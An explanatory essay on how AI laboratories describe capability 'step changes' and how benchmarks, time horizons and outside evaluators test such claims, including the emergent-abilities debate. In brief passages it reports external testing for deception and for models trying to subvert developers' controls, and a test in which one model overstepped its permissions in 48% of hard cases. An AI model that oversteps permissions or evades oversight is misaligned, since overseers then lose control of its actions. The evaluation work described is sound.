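# How AI laboratories describe capability jumps, and whether measurement bears them out

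## What is claimed at a launch, and who measures it

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release new models several times a year, and they often introduce the newest one as a "step change". The phrase alone doesn't indicate how large the gain is, what it is compared with, or who measured it. A model may far outperform the company's previous one and still trail a rival's, or it may double a score that was already doubling every few months. The most important comparison is therefore with the trend, so a capability jump here means a gain between models that is larger than the earlier trend would predict for the time elapsed. Anthropic's claim of a leap in hacking ability, made when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, raises the same questions about comparison and measurement.

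Some launch claims are closer to being checkable. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it said V4 was three to six months behind the leading frontier models (the most capable of the day), according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This claim says what V4 is being compared with and gives the gap in months. To check it, readers would also need to know which tests the estimate is based on and have results from someone other than DeepSeek. A company that admits a lag may still understate it, since one that is nine months behind would benefit from saying six.

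### The documents around a release

The launch post is a web article published on release day for customers, developers and reporters. It contains most of the adjectives describing the new model, usually near a table comparing its test scores with those of its predecessor and a few rivals. The company chooses the tests, the rivals and the settings.

The system card is the technical and safety report that a laboratory publishes with a model. Researchers, regulators and other laboratories read it, and it is the first place to look for the conditions behind a number in the launch post. It may also include outsiders' work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive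 behaviour. Its *Scheming research* gives an example of outside testing from July 2026, a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

In a risk report, a company argues, with evidence, that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The report may cover several models and need not coincide with a launch. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and sorted its public evidence into categories that include general capability tests, tests for particular threats, the observed behaviour of deployed models and their similarity to earlier generations. Of these, a capability jump would weaken the evidence from similarity, because an old model's good record is a poorer guide to a new model that can do much more. The public does not see the whole report. For the August 2026 edition, Anthropic gave METR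 a private version and other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

At a press briefing, executives describe a model to journalists, sometimes before release. Any figures reach the public through the resulting articles, often without the test conditions. Companies write securities filings for investors and are legally liable for material misstatements in them, so the numbers deserve some trust, but they mostly cover revenue, costs and computing contracts. US courts generally treat vague praise as "puffery" on which no investor could reasonably rely, so a phrase like "step change" is little more credible in a filing than elsewhere.

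### Benchmarks and saturation

Most of the figures in launch posts and system cards come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. A well-known example, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) tracks how scores on it have risen. When researchers published MMLU in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. The older GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

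A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates models. From 2024 on, frontier models all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a range narrow enough for chance to explain the differences. Saturation hides jumps, because even a much better model could score only about three points higher than GPT-4.1.

Researchers respond by writing harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam, one of MMLU's successors, appeared in early 2025 and also covers a range of academic subjects. By Lee's figures, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on it around its release, and Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% in April 2026. Laboratories often report two scores on this test, one with tools and one without. The two kinds of score are not comparable, because tools let a model look things up or run code.

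For a different kind of measure, METR paid programmers to do software tasks, timed them, and then estimated the length of task that each AI model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. This length, called the model's time horizon, was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The scale has no maximum, but it can still saturate. The longest tasks in the suite that Lee described take people about 30 hours. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, the suite has none left that would show the limit of its ability, and the estimate becomes imprecise.

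METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. If time horizons double every six or seven months, as Lee says, two months of ordinary progress should lengthen GPT-5.2's roughly six hours to about seven and a half, which is well inside the interval. The doubling may have been a real jump, but the measurement could not rule out that the model was exactly on trend.

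Benchmarks also have a limit that harder questions do not remove. Lee points out that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while much paid work depends on other people and on goals that change partway through. A jump in benchmark scores may therefore translate into a smaller improvement in paid work.

### Step and acceleration

If a model really is above the trend, it may reflect either a step or an acceleration. A step is a one-off rise, after which progress continues at the old rate. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate, which makes the trend line steeper.

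Suppose the best score on an imaginary capability scale is 100 points and has been rising by 1 point a month. In the first example, a model released in month 12 scores 6 points more than expected, and progress then returns to 1 point a month. In the second, the pace rises to 1.5 points a month in month 12 and stays there, with no sudden jump in the score.

| Month | Old trend | Step of 6 points in month 12 | Acceleration from month 12 |
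|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 118 | 112 |
| 18 | 118 | 124 | 121 |
| 24 | 124 | 130 | 130 |
| 36 | 136 | 142 | 148 |

In month 24, a one-time step and a lasting acceleration give the same score, 6 points above the old trend, or six months ahead of it. Nobody could tell them apart from that score alone. A year later, the step still puts the score six months ahead of the old trend, while the acceleration puts it twelve months ahead. The problem is worse on launch day, because a launch adds only one data point and it takes several to show a lasting change of slope. A company that announces an acceleration on the basis of one model is predicting how its next few models will score.

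A trend across several companies can steepen even if no single company speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, uses revenue as a rough gauge of how useful AI has become. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, at an annualised rate, 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd had data for. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate rose towards Anthropic's, without either company having to speed up. Whether the faster pace lasts depends on whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it is most of the market. A chart of the best model at each date can steepen in the same way when a laboratory that was already improving faster takes the lead.

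### Who measures from outside

Anyone with an account can test a model after its release, and much outside measurement relies on this access. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a company, runs its own tests on new models and ranks them. Neither needs the developer's cooperation to evaluate a released model, but they mostly have the same access as customers, and they get it after the launch post has shaped the news coverage.

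Other evaluators test models before release. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models on behalf of governments. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing before release since GPT-4. For o3, it gave testers early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments. According to its list of work, METR published summaries of pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 that September.

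METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it says that it makes use of "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. This makes METR less dependent on the companies than a fee would, but they could still withdraw the access.

Testing a model just before release can miss earlier risks, however well funded the testing is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that companies use new models internally, often long before the public can, and that some of the worst risks may arise during that use. Much also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot see if they have access only to the model. The paper is about safety, but the timing problem also applies to capability jumps. If a jump happens inside the company months before launch, a launch-day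 test dates it too late.

Outside evaluators began to get more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw text of the models' reasoning. On October 15, Anthropic announced it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with roughly the access of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions within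 categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors with quite different terms: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and takes no payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot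 with OpenAI* states that OpenAI may ask for redactions, that Transluce may not publish anything about the unreleased models, and that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors the same access as an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, which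 is hard to dispute on the published terms.

For measuring a capability jump, though, what these assessments cover matters more than where the assessors sit. OpenAI's four pilots are about whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice, not how much more capable the newest model is. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer. Its first large product, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This conflict will probably recur, because the best evidence about a laboratory's pace is also what its competitors would most like to have.

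### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties stated precautions to dangerous capabilities. METR prototyped the approach, and many developers have since adopted it in some form. The size of a jump can matter under such a policy because a large enough gain in ability, or in the speed of research, may take a company past a threshold at which it has promised to act. For example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

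## Turn the announcement into a claim that can be tested

A threshold is only useful if someone has defined what to measure, and launch announcements seldom include that definition. The description of Claude Mythos as a "step change" is an example. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26, 2026 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a public data store, which the company blamed on "human error" in configuring its publishing software. One file was a draft launch post that called Claude Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and promised "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), a second version differed only in calling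 the model Capybara.

The words "step change" came from a spokesperson, who told Fortune that the model was "a step change and the most capable we've built to date". They don't appear in any of the passages Nolan quotes from the draft. Only the second half of the spokesperson's description contains a comparison, and it is with Anthropic's own earlier models. In the article's opening lines, this became a step change "in AI performance", which sounds like a claim about the whole field. The leaked draft was easier to check than the official comment because it at least named an older model and three kinds of test.

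### Five readings of the phrase

"Step change" can mean that a model is better than its maker's last one, is the best model the public can use, is above the trend, begins a faster trend, or can do a kind of task no earlier model could. A model may fit several of these meanings, but none of them guarantees the others.

On the imaginary scale from the previous section, the best score starts at 100 and rises by 1 point a month, so the trend predicts 112 in month 12. Suppose that in month 12 the best public model scores only 107, and a company whose last model scored 98 releases one that scores 110. The company can truthfully announce a 12-point gain and the best score on the market, but its new model is 2 points below the trend, or two months late.

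The claim that a model is better than its maker's last one can be tested by running both on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. A lead larger than the usual variation between runs confirms the claim, and the absence of a lead refutes it. When OpenAI (2025) launched o3 and o4-mini, it announced "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities". That claim is about the product, and OpenAI credited the combination of better reasoning and full access to tools. Comparing o3 with tools to an older model without them would therefore be a fair test of the claim, but a poor measure of how much the model itself had improved. OpenAI made a more specific claim in the same post, that outside experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

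The answer also depends on which older model is the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one model, describes Mythos 5 as "far ahead" of Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) but "only modestly above" Claude Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic said Fable 5 exceeded any model it had "ever made generally available". That comparison excludes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never made generally available.

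**Best among public models.** This comparison needs every rival's best available model, on the same test and on a stated date. Companies often make this claim. Semafor reported that Sam Altman called GPT-5 the best model in the world at coding, writing and health care knowledge. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 AI model after 'code red' to counter Google competition* reported that Google pointed to Gemini 3's lead on several popular leaderboards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* calls the new model "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". "In the world" literally includes rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test, so a tester has to narrow the claim to public models.

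A table of scores in a launch document may not settle the ranking either. According to a footnote on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, "each lab's scores are based on unique tasks" for one security benchmark, CyScenarioBench, so that row can't be used to rank the laboratories.

A claim that a model is **above the trend** compares its score with a prediction. Testing it requires dated scores for earlier models on one scale, a rule for which models to include, and the range of scores that the fitted line predicts for the release date. A score above that range confirms the claim, but a model that scores within it may simply be on trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's gains as "above the previous trend we've observed". That refers to Anthropic's own observations, and a company can rise above its own trend merely by catching up with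 a competitor.

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic called the model "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases". This claim is similar but leaves out the time between releases.

**The start of a faster trend.** This can be tested only by checking whether the next several models follow a steeper line or return to the old slope. The closest a laboratory has come to such a claim is in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which had Anthropic's models attack simulated smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The amount the models could steal doubled every 1.1 months before Claude Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Cheng and colleagues write that the newer models "continue to follow this trend", although a shorter doubling time is an acceleration. The updated test contains only 12 exploits,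 so one extra success on a valuable contract could noticeably change the slope.

To test a claim that a model can do a new kind of task, testers should compare it with all earlier models, given the same tools and budget, and include those models' partial progress. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already come very close. If testers record only whether a model finished, going from 31 steps to 32 looks the same as going from none to 32.

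ExploitBench, a benchmark by outside researchers, provides better evidence of a new ability. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its own choosing. No other model did this in the standard setup. One other model did it with two flaws, but only when using its own special software.

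Some claims that a model is the first to do something are really claims that it does it better than earlier models. Anthropic called Mythos 5 its first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". As evidence, it reported that its scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time in blind comparisons. This is evidence that Mythos's hypotheses are better, but the older models may have produced compelling ones too.

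Claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are even harder to test. In August 2025, Altman said that GPT-5 was not AGI because it could not learn continuously, a reason that others could check. A year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" and said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His claim cannot be tested until someone specifies that definition.

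### A catalogue of launch phrases

The table sorts phrases from 2025 and 2026 by the reading that best fits each. The entries for Google and DeepSeek are reporters' paraphrases, so they show which comparison each company chose but not its exact words. HotHardware's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, A Smarter, Faster AI With A Unified Agent System* quotes OpenAI's phrase for GPT-5, and the phrase for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, comes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

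| Reading | Phrase | Model | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the maker's last model | "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities" | o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI, launch post, April 16, 2025 |
| Better than the maker's last model | "a significant leap in intelligence" | GPT-5 | OpenAI, quoted by HotHardware, August 2025 |
| Better than the maker's last model | "striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, system card, April 7, 2026 |
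| Better than the maker's last model | "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview" | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, system card, June 9, 2026 |
| Best among public models | Leads several popular leaderboards (paraphrase) | Gemini 3 | Google, reported by The Express Tribune, on the November 2025 launch |
| Best among public models | Three to six months behind the frontier (paraphrase) | DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek, reported by Transformer, April 2026 |
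| Best among public models | "strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, launch post, June 9, 2026 |
| Best among public models | "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, forum announcement, September 2026 |
| Above the trend | "above the previous trend we've observed" | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, system card, April 7, 2026 |
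| On the trend | "on the expected trendline of improvement" | Mythos 5, AI research ability | Anthropic, system card, June 9, 2026 |
| Start of a faster trend | "a doubling time of only 0.7 months" | Claude models since Opus 4.5 | Cheng and colleagues, May 22, 2026 |
| New kind of task | "a step-change from code generation to a general-purpose coding agent" | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, release notes, February 5, 2026 |
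| New kind of task | "our first model to consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses" | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, launch post, June 9, 2026 |
| Unclear | "a step change" | Mythos | Anthropic spokesperson, quoted by Nolan, March 26, 2026 |
| Unclear | "generational leap" | GPT-6 Astra | Brockman, quoted by Axios, September 3, 2026 |

"Step change" appears under three headings. OpenAI used it for a product that had gained tools, and later for a coding model that had supposedly become a different kind of thing. Anthropic's spokesperson applied it to Mythos as a whole. In May, Cheng and colleagues applied it only to the model's ability to develop exploits, which they called "a step-change over previous frontier models". This claim is the easiest to test because it covers one skill and makes one comparison.

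Nobody seems to have published a count of promotional language in AI launches, so the table is only a set of examples, and memorable phrases are more likely to get into it than dull ones. It can't be used to estimate how often companies exaggerate, or whether they do so more than they used to. A proper count would cover every launch by a fixed list of companies over a fixed period, with at least two people classifying the wording independently.

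### Different words for the same model

Anthropic described Mythos Preview in several documents on April 7, 2026. The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model to secure their software, and credited the model with "a leap in these cyber skills". In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", which describes its level of skill rather than the size of its gain. The system card called the leap "striking" in the abstract but only "appreciable" in the introduction.

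*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by outside testers at the British government's AI Security Institute, uses more restrained language than the announcement. It calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models" and adds that performance in the field had already been improving rapidly. This description leaves open whether the model was above the trend.

The launch post and system card for Mythos 5 differ mostly in what they compare the model with. The launch post says it has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world, while the system card says it is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. These claims can both be true if Mythos Preview was the previous leader. Someone who read only the opening of the launch post could easily imagine a second large jump, but further down Anthropic tells existing users to expect something "comparable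 to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases.

OpenAI's forum announcement of Astra has a similar gap. In the headline, OpenAI calls Astra the most aligned model in the world, meaning roughly the one that best follows its users' and makers' intentions, but further down it calls Astra "our most aligned model". On the launch page, OpenAI supports the narrower version with figures from a new test of whether models overstep their permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The comparison is specific, but it covers only one earlier OpenAI model and uses a test that OpenAI wrote.

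Laboratories can also be restrained. OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in December 2025 with "improvements in general intelligence, coding and long-context understanding", and in its release note for GPT-5.4 it cited accuracy, efficiency and "less back and forth". In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "comparable to" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and ahead on some, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5, so describing it as comparable was also good marketing.

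### Advertising and warnings

Launch language is advertising, which is the obvious reason to distrust it. Companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and they choose which results and endorsements to print. OpenAI's Astra page, for example, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, calling the model a significant leap for the frontier. Kamradt's opinion is more credible than OpenAI's own praise, but OpenAI chose to include it. Competitive pressure does not always produce grand language, though. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 plainly shortly after Altman reportedly declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3.

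The Mythos Preview announcement is the hardest to explain as advertising. Anthropic warned that the model could help attackers, kept it off general sale, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to the security programme. Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model, so it could have sold the model if it had wanted only sales.

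Anthropic probably sacrificed less than it seems. Usage credits are a discount on its own product, and they presumably cost less to supply than their face value. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay five times the later price of Opus 5, if that price was half of Fable 5's.

The list price was $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The leaked draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so a wide launch that spring may not have been realistic.

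A warning can also help sell a product. Telling large companies that a model can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws gives them a strong reason to want it, and two months later Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale as a "Mythos-class" model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, some of the difference in alarm came from how the two companies presented their models.

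Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that Anthropic was unlikely to be making up its claims. It had published demonstrations and recruited some of the world's biggest technology and security firms, so a false story would have been exposed quickly. This is a good argument against fabrication but a weaker one against exaggeration. A partner can easily confirm that a reported flaw is real. To find out how much the new model contributed, it would have to run older models on the same code with the same effort, and few partners have a reason to do that.

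Companies also have reasons to understate a gain. Under Anthropic's policy, if it releases a "significantly more capable" model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis, and a large enough acceleration of research would cross a capability threshold. Modest wording about dangerous abilities also makes a release easier to defend. The phrase "only modestly above" helped Anthropic argue that Mythos 5 had not greatly changed the danger, so it is weaker evidence of a small gain than it would be in an advertisement.

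The most credible statements are those that complicate the argument around them. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk remained low, but also wrote that the gains were above trend. It attributed the gains to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but said it held its conclusion about automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model". Neither admission helped its case, and outsiders can check the claim about the trend against the scores of earlier models.

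## Check whether the metric produced the jump

Comparing a new model's score with older scores works only if equal gains in score reflect roughly equal gains in ability, and on most benchmarks they don't. Models can improve steadily while their scores stay near zero for years, climb steeply over two or three releases and then level off. A laboratory that launches a model during the climb can truthfully report a large gain even if its research has not sped up.

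### When one mistake spoils the task

Many tests mark a task as passed or failed, with no partial credit. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*³⁰. The table gives the pass rates for tasks of different lengths.

| Steps in the task | 90% reliable per step | 95% reliable per step | 99% reliable per step |
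|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, it makes half as many mistakes, and its pass rate on the 30-step task rises fivefold, from 4% to 21%. At 99% per step, it passes 74% of the time. Few people would call the same improvement a leap on the one-step test. On the 100-step test, models with 90% and 95% accuracy per step both pass less than 1% of the time, while a model with 99% accuracy passes about 37% of the time, so the ability seems to appear suddenly.

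The same calculation can be run backwards to estimate the success rate per step from the reported scores. If a launch post shows a rise from 4% to 21% on tasks of about 30 steps, the thirtieth root of each score gives per-step success rates of about 90% and 95%. Companies seldom say how many steps a task takes, but a rough count is enough to see whether a large rise could come from a modest gain in reliability.

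Real tasks are more complicated. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, also treats a long task as a series of steps that must all succeed, but the chance of succeeding at each step can depend on success in the earlier ones. The pass rate is then the product of these differing chances, and it still climbs steeply if most of them approach 1 together. The formula fails for a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes, because a wrong step no longer ruins the result. If a new model is the first to check its work reliably, its pass rate may rise by more than its accuracy per step would predict, and the extra rise reflects a real new ability.

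The same arithmetic applies to METR's time horizon. If a model is equally reliable at every step, it completes half of its attempts at tasks of about 7 steps when it is 90% reliable per step, 14 steps at 95% and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the task length. A steady proportional fall in mistakes would therefore produce a time horizon that doubles every few months.

### Floors and ceilings

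Percentages also distort progress near the top and bottom of a scale, even on tests that mark each question separately. Converting a score *p* to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, or ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), shows this. A rise of five percentage points from 90% to 95% increases that ratio from 9 to 19 and adds 0.75 to the log-odds, while the same rise from 50% to 55% increases the ratio from 1 to 1.22 and adds only 0.20.

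If each model in a series gained exactly 1 unit of log-odds over the one before, starting near the bottom of the scale, their scores would be about 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The company that released the fifth or sixth model could announce a gain of 23 percentage points, while the company that released the last could announce only 3. Log-odds are also a convention, and they may not track ability better than percentages do. But if a jump is large on one scale and ordinary on the other, its size depends as much on the scale as on the model.

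The conversion also depends on the test's real floor and ceiling. On MMLU, the rise from GPT-4's 86.4% to GPT-4.1's 90.2% is a gain of 0.37 in plain log-odds. If 25%, the score from guessing, counts as zero and 93% counts as full marks, the gain is 0.92. If the true maximum is 92%, the gain is 1.2. One percentage point of doubt about the faulty questions therefore changes the result by almost a third, which makes a saturated benchmark poor evidence for or against a jump. Several cybersecurity tests were saturated by the time of Mythos Preview. Combining many tests into one index helps, because some of them will not yet be saturated.

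### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers were arguing about sudden gains before ChatGPT existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

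The main charts in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plot each model's score against the computation used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations. On addition, subtraction and multiplication problems from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests by many contributors, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation scored well above that level.

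One of their examples shows why people found the idea persuasive. In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar basic design but was trained with far more computation, later scored above chance.

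The charts' horizontal axis shows computation in powers of ten, not time, which limits what they can tell us about launch claims. According to Wei and colleagues, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and four- to five-digit addition and subtraction emerged in the model with 175 billion. The larger model used about 13 times as much computation, and there was no GPT-3 model in between, so gradual improvement over that range would appear as a single jump between two points. The threshold also varied between model families. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger models from other families had not.

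Wei and colleagues themselves recognized the problem with all-or-nothing marking. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that even small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They doubted that the marking fully explained the abrupt gains, partly because such gains also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to mark.

#### The mirage argument

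In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in ability mainly to how answers were scored. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they wrote that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous ones produce smooth and predictable change. They disputed the claim that the improvement was sudden and unpredictable, but didn't deny that larger models were better.

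"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested in three settings whether the choice of metric can produce an apparent jump. The first was arithmetic, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy rose abruptly with model size when only exact answers counted, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct. A larger test also showed that small models' accuracy was above chance. A test with 100 questions cannot reliably distinguish a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts from one that is never right.

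Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two marking rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that gives a mark only if the model rates the correct option highest. Marking rules therefore affected classification tasks more than Wei and colleagues had thought. When the team rescored Google's LaMDA models using the probabilities the models gave to each option, the sudden rises disappeared.

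Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image models. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly at a certain size. This is strong evidence that a metric can produce a jump. It can't show that every reported jump arose that way, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

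#### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) is the best-known reply. Du and colleagues took copies of models that had been saved during training and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using accuracy and two continuous measures. One was the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which squares the difference between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), adds up the squares for each question and averages these sums over all questions.

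All three measures stayed near chance until pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell below a certain level, and then they improved. Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by that level of loss instead of by model size. Their result shows that right-or-wrong marking can't fully explain the pattern on these two exams. However, a curve that stays flat and then starts to rise may rise gradually, and we can't tell from a loss threshold how quickly a laboratory will cross it.

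Some abilities may require a minimum number of layers, the stages through which a model processes information. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a model of the usual type cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers. Changing the metric cannot enable a model with too few layers to solve it. This is weak evidence about commercial models, which can write out intermediate results and so spread a problem over many passes through the network.

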